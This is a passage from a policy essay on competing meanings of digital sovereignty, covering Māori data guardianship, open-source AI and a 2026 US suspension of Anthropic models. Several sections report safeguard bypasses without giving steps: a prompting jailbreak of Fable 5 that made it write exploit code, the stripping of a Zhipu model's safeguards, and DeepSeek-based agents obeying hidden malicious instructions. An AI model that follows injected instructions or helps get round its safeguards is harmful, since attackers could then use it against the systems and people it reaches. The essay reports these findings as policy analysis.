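Te Hiku Media keeps the recordings under its own *Kaitiakitanga License*. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and a guardian has duties towards a thing but no right to sell it. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the speech that people contribute and may use it only for purposes that fit Māori values and help to revitalise the language. The licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, and contributors retain ownership of their data, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. An open-source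 licence, by contrast, normally lets anyone use the material for any purpose.

Te Hiku has refused to sell the data, and it publicly opposed Lionbridge, a translation company that wanted Māori recordings. The Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru found this somewhat inconsistent. He wrote that Māori themselves sell dictionaries and withhold newly coined words for phones and printers, and that nobody objects until a Māori-owned business is under threat. He is partly right, because "for the benefit of Māori" can mean whatever the guardian decides. But Māori who dislike how Te Hiku uses their language can complain to the iwi that own Te Hiku, whereas Lionbridge answers to its shareholders.

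### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign collected.

Te Hiku's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They ask where OpenAI got the data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from the recordings and release it. The complaint is partly about money, since a company could sell Māori speakers a service built from their own voices, and partly about who decides how those voices are used. Te Hiku spent years earning the trust of elders, while OpenAI obtained more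 data without asking anyone.

### The argument for collective consent

The view behind the essay can be set out as an argument.

1. A people has the right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.
2. Its language and recordings belong to that heritage, and no single member can sign them away.
3. Training a model on them affects the whole people.
4. Therefore a developer needs the people's consent, as well as the consent of the speaker or the website.

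Article 31 supports the first premise. Kevin Shedlock, a researcher quoted in The Spinoff, supports the second. He calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe at any one time. The Declaration gives weaker support for authority over language, because Article 13 gives peoples the right to use, develop and pass on their languages but does not mention stopping others from using them.

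The third premise is plausible for small languages. If most learners hear Māori from a chatbot, they may take its mistakes for correct Māori. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, argues that such systems "displace the authority" of the people who have protected the language (quoted in Sapignoli and Hudson).

These peoples claim the right to decide how their data is used, which includes allowing its use in AI on conditions. A people that kept all its data out of AI would probably get worse AI. Storslett herself warned that models without representative data can give unreliable health assessments, and facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets has already misidentified Māori customers. Māori speakers also benefit from software that understands them. At New Zealand's national kapa haka festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a piece about the dangers and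 benefits of AI that it had partly composed with ChatGPT.

The argument is therefore strong for recordings of elders and for knowledge with customary restrictions, but weaker for the language as a whole. A student in Glasgow who writes a blog in Māori needs nobody's permission, and it is hard to see why a Māori speaker who wants ChatGPT to learn from her podcast should need it either.

### Who may consent for a people

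Even in the strong cases, someone has to give consent. About 2,500 people agreed to the terms of Te Hiku, a broadcaster owned by five iwi, but neither they nor the iwi can speak for all Māori.

One reply is to let the group that the data comes from decide how it is used. Keegan's team recorded a respected speaker named Katipa reading thousands of sentences and built a synthetic voice in the dialect of her region. The university could have released the voice, but Keegan has instead been discussing its guardianship with the three iwi Katipa belongs to. According to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), other iwi could use the model as a template for their own voices. This approach works well for one voice in one dialect, but it would work badly for a model of the whole language, because a single iwi's refusal would either block everyone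 else or have no effect.

Another reply is that peoples already have institutions for making collective decisions. Inuit organisations in Canada decided through their own governance to hold a national health survey, and they run every stage of it. Article 18 of the Declaration provides that peoples choose their representatives by their own procedures. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact's *EMRIP19 Agenda Item 8* (2026) likewise calls for customary law and collective decision-making to govern the use of knowledge in AI. Disagreement within a people is not an objection specific to Indigenous authority, since governments also bind citizens who voted against them.

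The difficulty is greater where a state refuses to recognise a people or its institutions, because a developer may not know whom to ask, or may ask whomever the government suggests. A Russian legal scholar told the UN panel that the technology company Yandex now supports 21 of the country's Indigenous languages, with help from a federal agency, and called such work a priority of state language policy. This support may be useful to speakers, but on its own it gives them no authority over how Yandex uses their languages.

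### Data already public

Much of the Māori audio on the web is there because someone chose to publish it. A defender of Whisper could argue that OpenAI only trained it on recordings that anyone is free to hear.

When New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gave recordings to Te Hiku for its language tools, it supplied only material it had already broadcast, and still attached conditions (RNZ, 2024). Nobody was to make money from the access, and Te Hiku could rebroadcast or reuse the recordings only as agreed. The example supports the argument that consenting to a broadcast does not mean consenting to every later use of the recording. It does not show that the consent must be collective, because RNZ was acting as an ordinary owner of recordings, and any novelist or musician could make the same complaint about AI training.

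Some public material seems beyond anyone's control. Keegan's 2025 report for the University of Waikato lists a Māori Bible, historic newspapers and records of parliamentary debates as material for testing language models. Speeches in parliament are public so that people can repeat and criticise them, and a tribal veto over such use would be hard to defend. A reasonable rule might exempt official records but require consent for oral histories, even those that are easy to download.

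### Data inside a trained model

An Indigenous people can demand that a museum return a carving, but a recording used to train a model cannot be returned in the same way, because training spreads its influence across the model's parameters instead of storing it as a separate file.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper without Māori. A Hugging Face engineer replied that only OpenAI could do this because only it had the training data. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it, so he suggested setting the probability of Māori to zero to stop the model from choosing it. The model would still retain what it had learned from Māori data. Anyone running their own copy could also leave the setting out, and OpenAI cannot recall copies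 already downloaded.

These facts strengthen the case for asking first, since a refusal after release comes too late, but later remedies still have value. OpenAI could leave the recordings out of its next model. Under Article 11 of the Declaration, states must provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent, which can include payment as well as return. In the same discussion, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku made a much easier request. He wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how the company had obtained it, and did not want access to the data itself.

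### Indigenous AI and its infrastructure

Indigenous researchers have also begun to write their own rules for building AI. After workshops in Honolulu in 2019 with people from fourteen communities, they published a position paper with seven principles, including accountability and partnership with local communities. Newer, more practical work includes ten rules for developers on decolonising AI (2025) and a ten-year plan from an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander workshop in March 2025. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance devoted its 2026 meeting in Mexico City to AI.

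Limited funding constrains these efforts. Keegan concluded that an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much to build. He recommends adapting existing models and keeping the Māori material in repositories that Māori control. His voice project relied on an unsolicited grant from Google and a year of free hosting from a Wellington company. Sapignoli and Hudson describe a similar compromise in a University of Waikato research programme that Hudson led. The programme set out to decolonise AI but ended up adapting existing technology and asserting control over as many parts of the chain as it could.

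Keolu Fox and colleagues propose extending Indigenous control to physical infrastructure, with small data centres on tribal land in the United States that run on renewable energy and follow Indigenous rules. This would give a tribe the possession of its data that OCAP requires, though the chips would presumably still come from the same companies that supply everyone else.

### Which governments have given the claim legal force

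The Declaration is a resolution and does not bind states by itself. According to the Expert Mechanism, many states have yet to put free, prior and informed consent into national law. The Mechanism itself only advises what governments and companies "should" do.

| Government | What it has done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | An act of 2021 commits the federal government to aligning its laws with the Declaration, and the action plan covers Indigenous data | Duties on private AI developers |
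| New Zealand | Māori experts designed a data governance model for the public service | Government agencies make little use of it |
| Australia | A code of ethics covers research with Indigenous people, and the government says it supports Indigenous data sovereignty | A general law on Indigenous data |
| Chile | The government consults Indigenous organisations on statistical surveys | Any specific law on Indigenous data as a collective right |

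Canada has gone furthest of the four, but even its act would not have stopped OpenAI from collecting recordings. The European Union's statement to the UN panel, *19th Session* (2026), supports consent and Indigenous data governance in AI. But the Berlin Declaration's definition of digital sovereignty covers states, individuals, businesses and institutions, and gives no separate standing to a people such as the Sámi, who live in two EU countries. For now, Te Hiku must rely on its licence, which works through ordinary contract and copyright law and is of limited use against a company that never agreed to it.

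A patent treaty agreed by members of the World Intellectual Property Organization in May 2024 offers one model for a binding rule. It requires states to make patent applicants disclose which Indigenous people supplied the traditional knowledge behind an invention. The treaty does not cover AI training or oblige anyone to share profits. A similar disclosure rule for training data would make developers answer Mahelona's questions about Whisper, but it would not give Māori the power to refuse the use of their data.

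## Open-source advocates: freedom to run, inspect, change and leave

Open-source advocates reject limits like those in Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga* licence because they want everyone to be free to use software for any purpose. For them, digital sovereignty belongs to the user or a community of users, and the threat to it is usually the supplier. They care less about the supplier's nationality than about whether users could carry on without that supplier.

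The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, uses a broad definition of digital sovereignty: "the capacity to control one's digital destiny". It also wants to protect users from governments, including their own, so it opposes encryption backdoors that would let the police read private messages. Under the Chinese government's definition, sovereignty belongs to the state, so users cannot claim it against their own government.

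### The four freedoms

The American programmer Richard Stallman launched the GNU Project in 1983 to write an operating system that its users would control. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free software if its users have four freedoms, numbered from zero in the programmers' fashion:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
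- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute their own modified versions.

"Free" refers to liberty, so a company may charge for free software. Freedom 1 requires access to the source code, the text that programmers write, because the translated version that a computer runs is very hard for people to read. Freedoms 2 and 3 help even users who cannot program. For example, a town council without programmers can hire any company to fix a fault, or copy a fix from a neighbouring town.

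The GNU Project argues that without these freedoms, the program controls its users and the developer controls the program, which makes it "an instrument of unjust power". The claim about control is easier to accept than the claim about injustice. Someone who buys a closed photo editor when ten others are available has not obviously suffered an injustice. A ministry whose tax records open only in one company's software is in a much worse position, because the company can raise its price every year.

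The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, stresses practical benefits more. Its definition covers almost the same programs, and its requirements include source code, permission to create derivative works, and no discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) adopts this definition for software.

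### What an AI model needs

Source code determines what an ordinary program does, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. An open-weight release therefore gives users only some of the four freedoms.

| Freedom | What users of a model need | What an open-weight release usually gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Parameters, code to run them, and chips | The first two, though some licences exclude certain uses or users |
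| Study and change | Parameters, training code and knowledge of the training data | They can test the model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), but cannot see what it learned from or rebuild it |
| Redistribute copies | A licence that allows it | Usually yes |
| Distribute modified versions | A licence that allows it | Usually yes, sometimes with conditions |

The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) addresses this problem by requiring developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models fall short because their developers withhold the training code or the details of the data. Some also fail because of restrictive licences.

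The OSI requires a description of the training data but not the data itself, because a developer may have no right to publish some of it, such as patients' scans. Some free-software advocates consider this too weak because nobody can rebuild a model exactly from a description of its data. To meet the OSI's standard, OpenAI would still have to answer most of Keoni Mahelona's questions about where it got its Māori recordings.

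OpenEuroLLM, a €38 million project with €20 million of EU money, is meant to go further. It will release its pre-training datasets and training pipelines for models covering all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026). Its budget is tiny compared with those of frontier developers, so users who want full openness will probably have to accept a weaker model.

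### Sovereignty without ownership

If the user is the holder, a country might gain digital sovereignty without owning the technology it uses. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A user is sovereign over a program if nobody else can stop the user from running it or dictate how it works.
2. A user who has a copy, the source code and the four freedoms can keep running the program and can change how it works.
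3. An open-source licence gives these freedoms to everyone, wherever the user and the developer live.
4. Therefore a user can be sovereign over a program that foreigners wrote and own.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because the OSI forbids discrimination against persons or groups. If a sanctions order forced an American developer to stop serving a Danish ministry, the ministry's copy would keep running.

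The first premise covers only the software layer of the AI stack. The second is the weakest because it assumes that users are able to do whatever they are permitted to do. A licence permits the ministry to repair the program but does not supply the engineers to do it.

### Upkeep and hardware

Software needs constant repair because attackers keep finding flaws in it. According to the European Commission, the main weaknesses of European open source include a lack of sustained funding after a project's early stage and uncertainty about maintenance and security. Since 2018, the Commission's Next Generation Internet programme has put about €190 million into more than 1,700 projects, 32% of which have secured renewed or additional funding.

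When a supplier changes course, users can take the last open version and develop it themselves, which is known as forking. In 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, moved it to a more restrictive licence. Within days the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle, among others. The right to fork protected users everywhere, but most of the companies with enough engineers to use it were American.

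A model ages differently. It will keep summarising hospital letters as well as it did on the first day, but it won't contain information about new drugs, and newer models will outperform it. A hospital can fine-tune its copy or connect it to a current database, but training a successor would take far more compute.

Running a large model is also expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need 13 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the 16 chips cost about $350,000 a year. A hospital group could afford that, but a village school could not. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on one chip, which would cost about $22,000 a year.

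*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes open weights as available to anyone with access to the necessary computing power. A user who rents that power from an American cloud company is still exposed to American orders, but less so than a customer of a closed model. If the cloud company cuts the user off, the user can run a copy of the model on another host, which a ChatGPT customer cannot do.

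These freedoms belong to whoever runs the software, so a patient who uses a hospital's chatbot cannot inspect or change it, even if the underlying model is open.

### Licences and later versions

Developers can also release the next version of a model on worse terms, or not at all. A user who received the earlier version under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, keeps the right to use it, because the licence is irrevocable for anyone who complies with it.

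Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a 2026 joint report by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Such a term breaks the OSI's rule against discrimination, so a model released under it is open-weight but not open source. More such terms would be unsurprising, since Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds it uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models will last.

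The Chinese government could also stop future releases. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, interprets the government's proposed export controls as a signal that Beijing could do this, although it is not doing so now. Users could keep their existing copies but would gradually fall behind.

### Values trained into a model

Freedom 1, the freedom to study and change software, is less useful for a model than for a program. A programmer who suspects a program favours one party's candidates can search the source code for the rule. A model's biases are spread across billions of parameters, so the user has to test it with many questions and look for a pattern. Fine-tuning can remove a bias the user has found, but it can't reliably remove one that nobody has noticed.

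The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that Chinese systems align more closely with Communist Party ideology with every new model. This has not deterred foreign users, as the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) indicates. Whether it should deter them depends on how they use the system. A slanted account of the Tiananmen protests would be a serious fault in a school's history tutor but would hardly ever come up in software that sorts refund requests.

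American and European developers also train values into their models, so domestic ownership would not solve the problem for users who disagree with their own country's developers. The argument for sovereignty without ownership therefore still holds in a weaker form, because an open licence lets a user with money and engineers keep a working tool indefinitely and change it to some extent.

### "Open source first"

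The EU has partly accepted this argument. The European Commission published its Open Source Strategy together with the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary American ones, and wants open source to provide an alternative. The strategy's four objectives are to use open source for technological sovereignty, strengthen the communities and companies that produce it, make public administrations' systems open and interoperable, and promote European standards and solutions abroad.

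The Commission estimates that all the measures will cost €2 billion over seven years, from public and private sources. That is less than €300 million a year, or about 0.1% of the annual IT bill. A planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument is meant to address the upkeep problem, and the Commission intends to track how many of the EU's critical software dependencies the instrument supports.

Article 41 of the proposed act is titled "Promoting open source solutions and open source first". It would require the EU and its member states to take measures to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build cloud and AI systems. Public bodies could weigh this against functionality, security, total cost and other justified criteria. CNLL (2026), which represents French open-source companies, calls this a strong title with a weak body. It is right, because the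 article would place no obligation on a city, which could renew a proprietary contract without considering any alternative.

Other free-software groups have similar complaints. *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), from the French association April, criticises the Commission for refusing to give free software genuine priority in the public sector. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for "Public Money? Public Code!", the principle that taxpayer-funded software should be free software. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) says a paradigm shift is possible, but only with binding rules and long-term funding. *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), from APELL, a European association of open-source companies, welcomes the Commission's ambition but doubts that some of the measures will work as promised.

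The Commission has a reasonable case for flexibility, since a hospital should not replace reliable software with something worse to satisfy a principle. But it could have written cost and functionality as exceptions to a binding rule, with a duty to publish the reasons for using them. The proposal would still require every member state to have a national strategy with measures to support cloud systems built on open hardware and software, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

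### Which comes first, openness or jurisdiction?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, says that "Europe's digital sovereignty starts with open source". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a member, quotes that line and wants governments to use open-source tools and employ full-time developers, designers and community managers to work on them. It also asks companies to let users leave easily and take their data with them. It sees no point in replacing a few American technology giants with "a handful of giants based elsewhere".

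EuroStack, the campaign for European-built technology, puts jurisdiction first. In *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, Fermigier (2025) explains that a cloud provider would first have to pass a test of European control, based on where its ultimate parent company is located and who holds more than half of the voting rights. Only providers that passed could earn points for using open-source software and for "operational reversibility", meaning that another company could take over running the service.

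These rules would exclude an American-owned provider at the first stage even if it used only open-source software, while a European provider with closed software would only lose points. EuroStack's order makes sense for a cloud service, because the owner runs the machines and can receive a foreign court order. It makes less sense for open-source software that a ministry runs itself, because the licence has already removed most of the foreign owner's power. Operational reversibility is a good test in both cases, since a right to leave is of little use if no one else can run the service.

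### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models are the hardest practical test of this argument. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that most top American models are available only through paid subscriptions or APIs, while many top Chinese ones are free to download and adapt. A company that wants to run a leading model on machines of its choice therefore often ends up using a Chinese one.

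*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers use models on other companies' servers, so this is evidence that the models are popular, but not that companies are running their own copies.

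The two House committee chairs, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's three case studies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models with service providers in the United States, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families for more than trivial uses. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, and no developer in China could switch off the copies the two companies held.

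The chairs nevertheless regard this adoption as a security risk. They compare it to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Even six months is much less than the years it took to replace phone masts.

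The comparison works better for tracing a model's origin. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The public learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an independent developer identified it.

### The security evidence

In their April letter to Airbnb, the chairs warned that sensitive prompts might reach systems outside the company's control, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. This concern is serious for a chatbot that runs on servers in China, but weaker for downloaded parameters, because only the surrounding software can send data elsewhere. Airbnb's prompts do go to outside hosts, but those hosts are in the United States.

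The evidence about the models' behaviour is more troubling. CNAS reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions, which an attacker might hide in a web page the agent reads. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. These findings show that a company can control where a model runs without knowing how it will behave. They do not show that anyone planted the flaws, and DeepSeek's results may not apply to Qwen.

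Open weights at least let outsiders look for such flaws for as long as they like, without the developer's permission. The chairs reply that ordinary tests may miss them. That is true of closed models too, although a company can more easily sue an American supplier than a Chinese one it has never paid.

The most alarming finding concerns Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the model's safeguards originally blocked about 95% of harmful requests, and an estimated $4,400 of work cut that to between 3% and 6%. Anyone who removes the safeguards is using the freedom to change the model, and nobody can recall the copies. But attackers can download the model whether or not Airbnb uses a Chinese one, so the finding is a reason not to release such models and hardly a reason not to adopt them.

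Chinese state media portray the security claims as a campaign. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes experts who expect the campaign to damage American innovation. The chairs acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models could offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). American companies would therefore lose something by giving up these models, but that does not make the models safe.

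### Who decides what a company may run

The chairs want the United States to build its own open-weight models and give the developers access to federal computing resources. They therefore accept that openness is useful, but object to the Chinese origin of the models US companies are using. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists other recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

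An open-source advocate could accept the first ban more easily than the second. A government that decides what runs on its own systems, or on its contractors' systems, is choosing as a user or a customer. But if it forbids a private power company to run a model that the company has tested and prefers, it puts its own judgement about national security above the user's freedom to run software for any purpose. That judgement may be correct, since a power failure would hurt many people who had no say in the company's choice of software.

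The chairs also recommend a standard for recording where models come from, and the Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure would help users whatever they think of China. For example, programmers who pay for Cursor could decide whether to let a model built on Moonshot's write their code.

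## The five meanings applied to one case: the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government stopped foreigners from using two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, five months before the House chairs recommended restricting foreign models inside the United States. The order lasted 18 days. Politicians in many countries took it as proof that they needed digital sovereignty, but whether it supports them depends on which meaning of the term they have in mind.

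### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards to keep attackers from using that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to fix flaws in their own systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple and Cisco, had access to Mythos through this scheme.

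Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and among its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who required a licence for any such access and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

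Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic itself said only that the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter explained in general terms that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. It later confirmed that the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them.

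Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. If a Chinese model could already do what Amazon described, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from China. The government may have feared that a better bypass would expose the model's full abilities, but Anthropic said nobody had found one.

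The order also applied export law more broadly than earlier guidance had. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, but never receive the model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over this on 23 June. The export controls that China proposed in October are narrower on this point, since they would not require a licence for API access.

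### The return of access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

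*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. It promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models.

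Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to.

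### Reactions in Europe, Britain and Canada

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the order ended that access days later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects politicians' responses. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that others could cut off a dependent nation overnight. Jordan Bardella of the National Rally called for France to speed up its support for the French developer Mistral, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for Dutch models. President Macron said "we won't buy any models" that their makers could switch off overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

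The European Commission responded more mildly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

Downing Street reportedly spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The government denied that the prime minister had sought one (Miller, 2026, *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*). A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Britain's role as a trusted tester evidently did not secure it access to them.

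When a peer asked what the government meant by sovereign AI, the minister defined it as "building leverage over key parts of the value chain" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain would make things other countries cannot do without, starting with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was unusually calm. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be making a mistake if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

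### Was it a kill switch aimed at foreigners?

Many Europeans called the order the kill switch they had long feared. Christakis disagrees, arguing that American export law works by restricting foreigners and that the administration had no equally quick way to stop Americans from using an American model. The administration had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone. If so, the order's distinction between Americans and foreigners was a by-product of the law used to issue it.

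This is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June, when every organisation that regained Mythos 5 was American. A French hospital network and an American one lost the same protection for two weeks before the government restored it only in the United States. Whatever its original aim, the administration ranked users by country, which also unsettled members of American-led technology alliances.

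### Injury and remedy under each meaning

Under the European meaning, the harm is undue reliance. Losing a tool for defending power grids and banks counts as harm, while losing a chatbot released three days earlier hardly does, because the Berlin Declaration's signatories want to be able to act independently "where it matters most". The remedy is to have alternatives and to account for the risk when purchasing. A service that Washington can stop would fail level 2 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, but most public contracts would need only level 1, so European authorities could often keep buying such services.

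The Chinese government's meaning of digital sovereignty can be used either to justify or to criticise the suspension. Cyber sovereignty entitles a state to regulate companies on its own soil, as Washington did. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the American approach now closely resembles the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control over its developers. But China's 2023 AI initiative also opposes unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, and a worldwide ban on foreign users fits that description. The licence requirement also covered re-exports (transfers from one foreign country to another), so it applied well beyond American territory. A state that accepts the Chinese meaning would remedy this by developing its own technology and controlling who receives it.

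For governments that understand sovereignty as computing power on home soil, the injury is harder to identify, because the order did not stop any machines in their territory. A country full of new data centres would have lost Fable 5 as quickly as one with none, and the French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off. Domestic data centres do give a country somewhere to run a replacement, but it also needs a model that nobody abroad can withdraw. Britain's search for leverage is a variation on this approach, meant to make a foreign government hesitate before it acts. The reported answer of "zero chance" suggests that Britain does not yet have much leverage, though most of the hardware money is still to be spent.

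Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the suspension is at most a secondary injury. If a developer trained a model on a people's recordings without asking, the wrong happened before the release, and neither the order nor its withdrawal corrected it. The government took control from the company and later returned part of it, but the people whose data was used had no say in either decision. The remedy is consent and disclosure before training, along with tools that a people owns, such as Te Hiku's speech recogniser. The order also classified people without regard to Indigenous nations. The Mohawk community of Akwesasne lies on both sides of the border between the United States and Canada, so Mohawk neighbours could have had different rights to use a model.

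Open-source advocates have the simplest explanation of why Americans lost access too. No customer of any nationality had a copy of either model, so nobody could keep using them when Anthropic switched off its service. Their remedy is open weights, which Lutnick would also have found harder to restrict by law because American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. But nobody could have recalled or repaired an open-weight model if Amazon's finding had been as dangerous as officials feared.

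| Meaning | Who is sovereign? | Over what? | Against whom? | By what means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Union, its members, and their people and companies | AI services that important work depends on | The US government and the suppliers it can command | Alternative suppliers and purchasing rules |
| China | The state | AI offered in its territory or exported from it | Foreign governments that interfere or cut off supply | Domestic technology, licences and export controls |
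| National capacity | The state | Compute that can run a replacement | Anyone abroad who might refuse to rent or sell | Data centres on home soil |
| Indigenous peoples | The people | Its data, including data used to train the models | The developer, and any state that decides in its place | Consent, disclosure and its own tools |
| Open-source advocates | The user | A working copy of a model | The developer, and any government that can command it | Open weights and irrevocable licences |

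### Does a country need its own frontier model?

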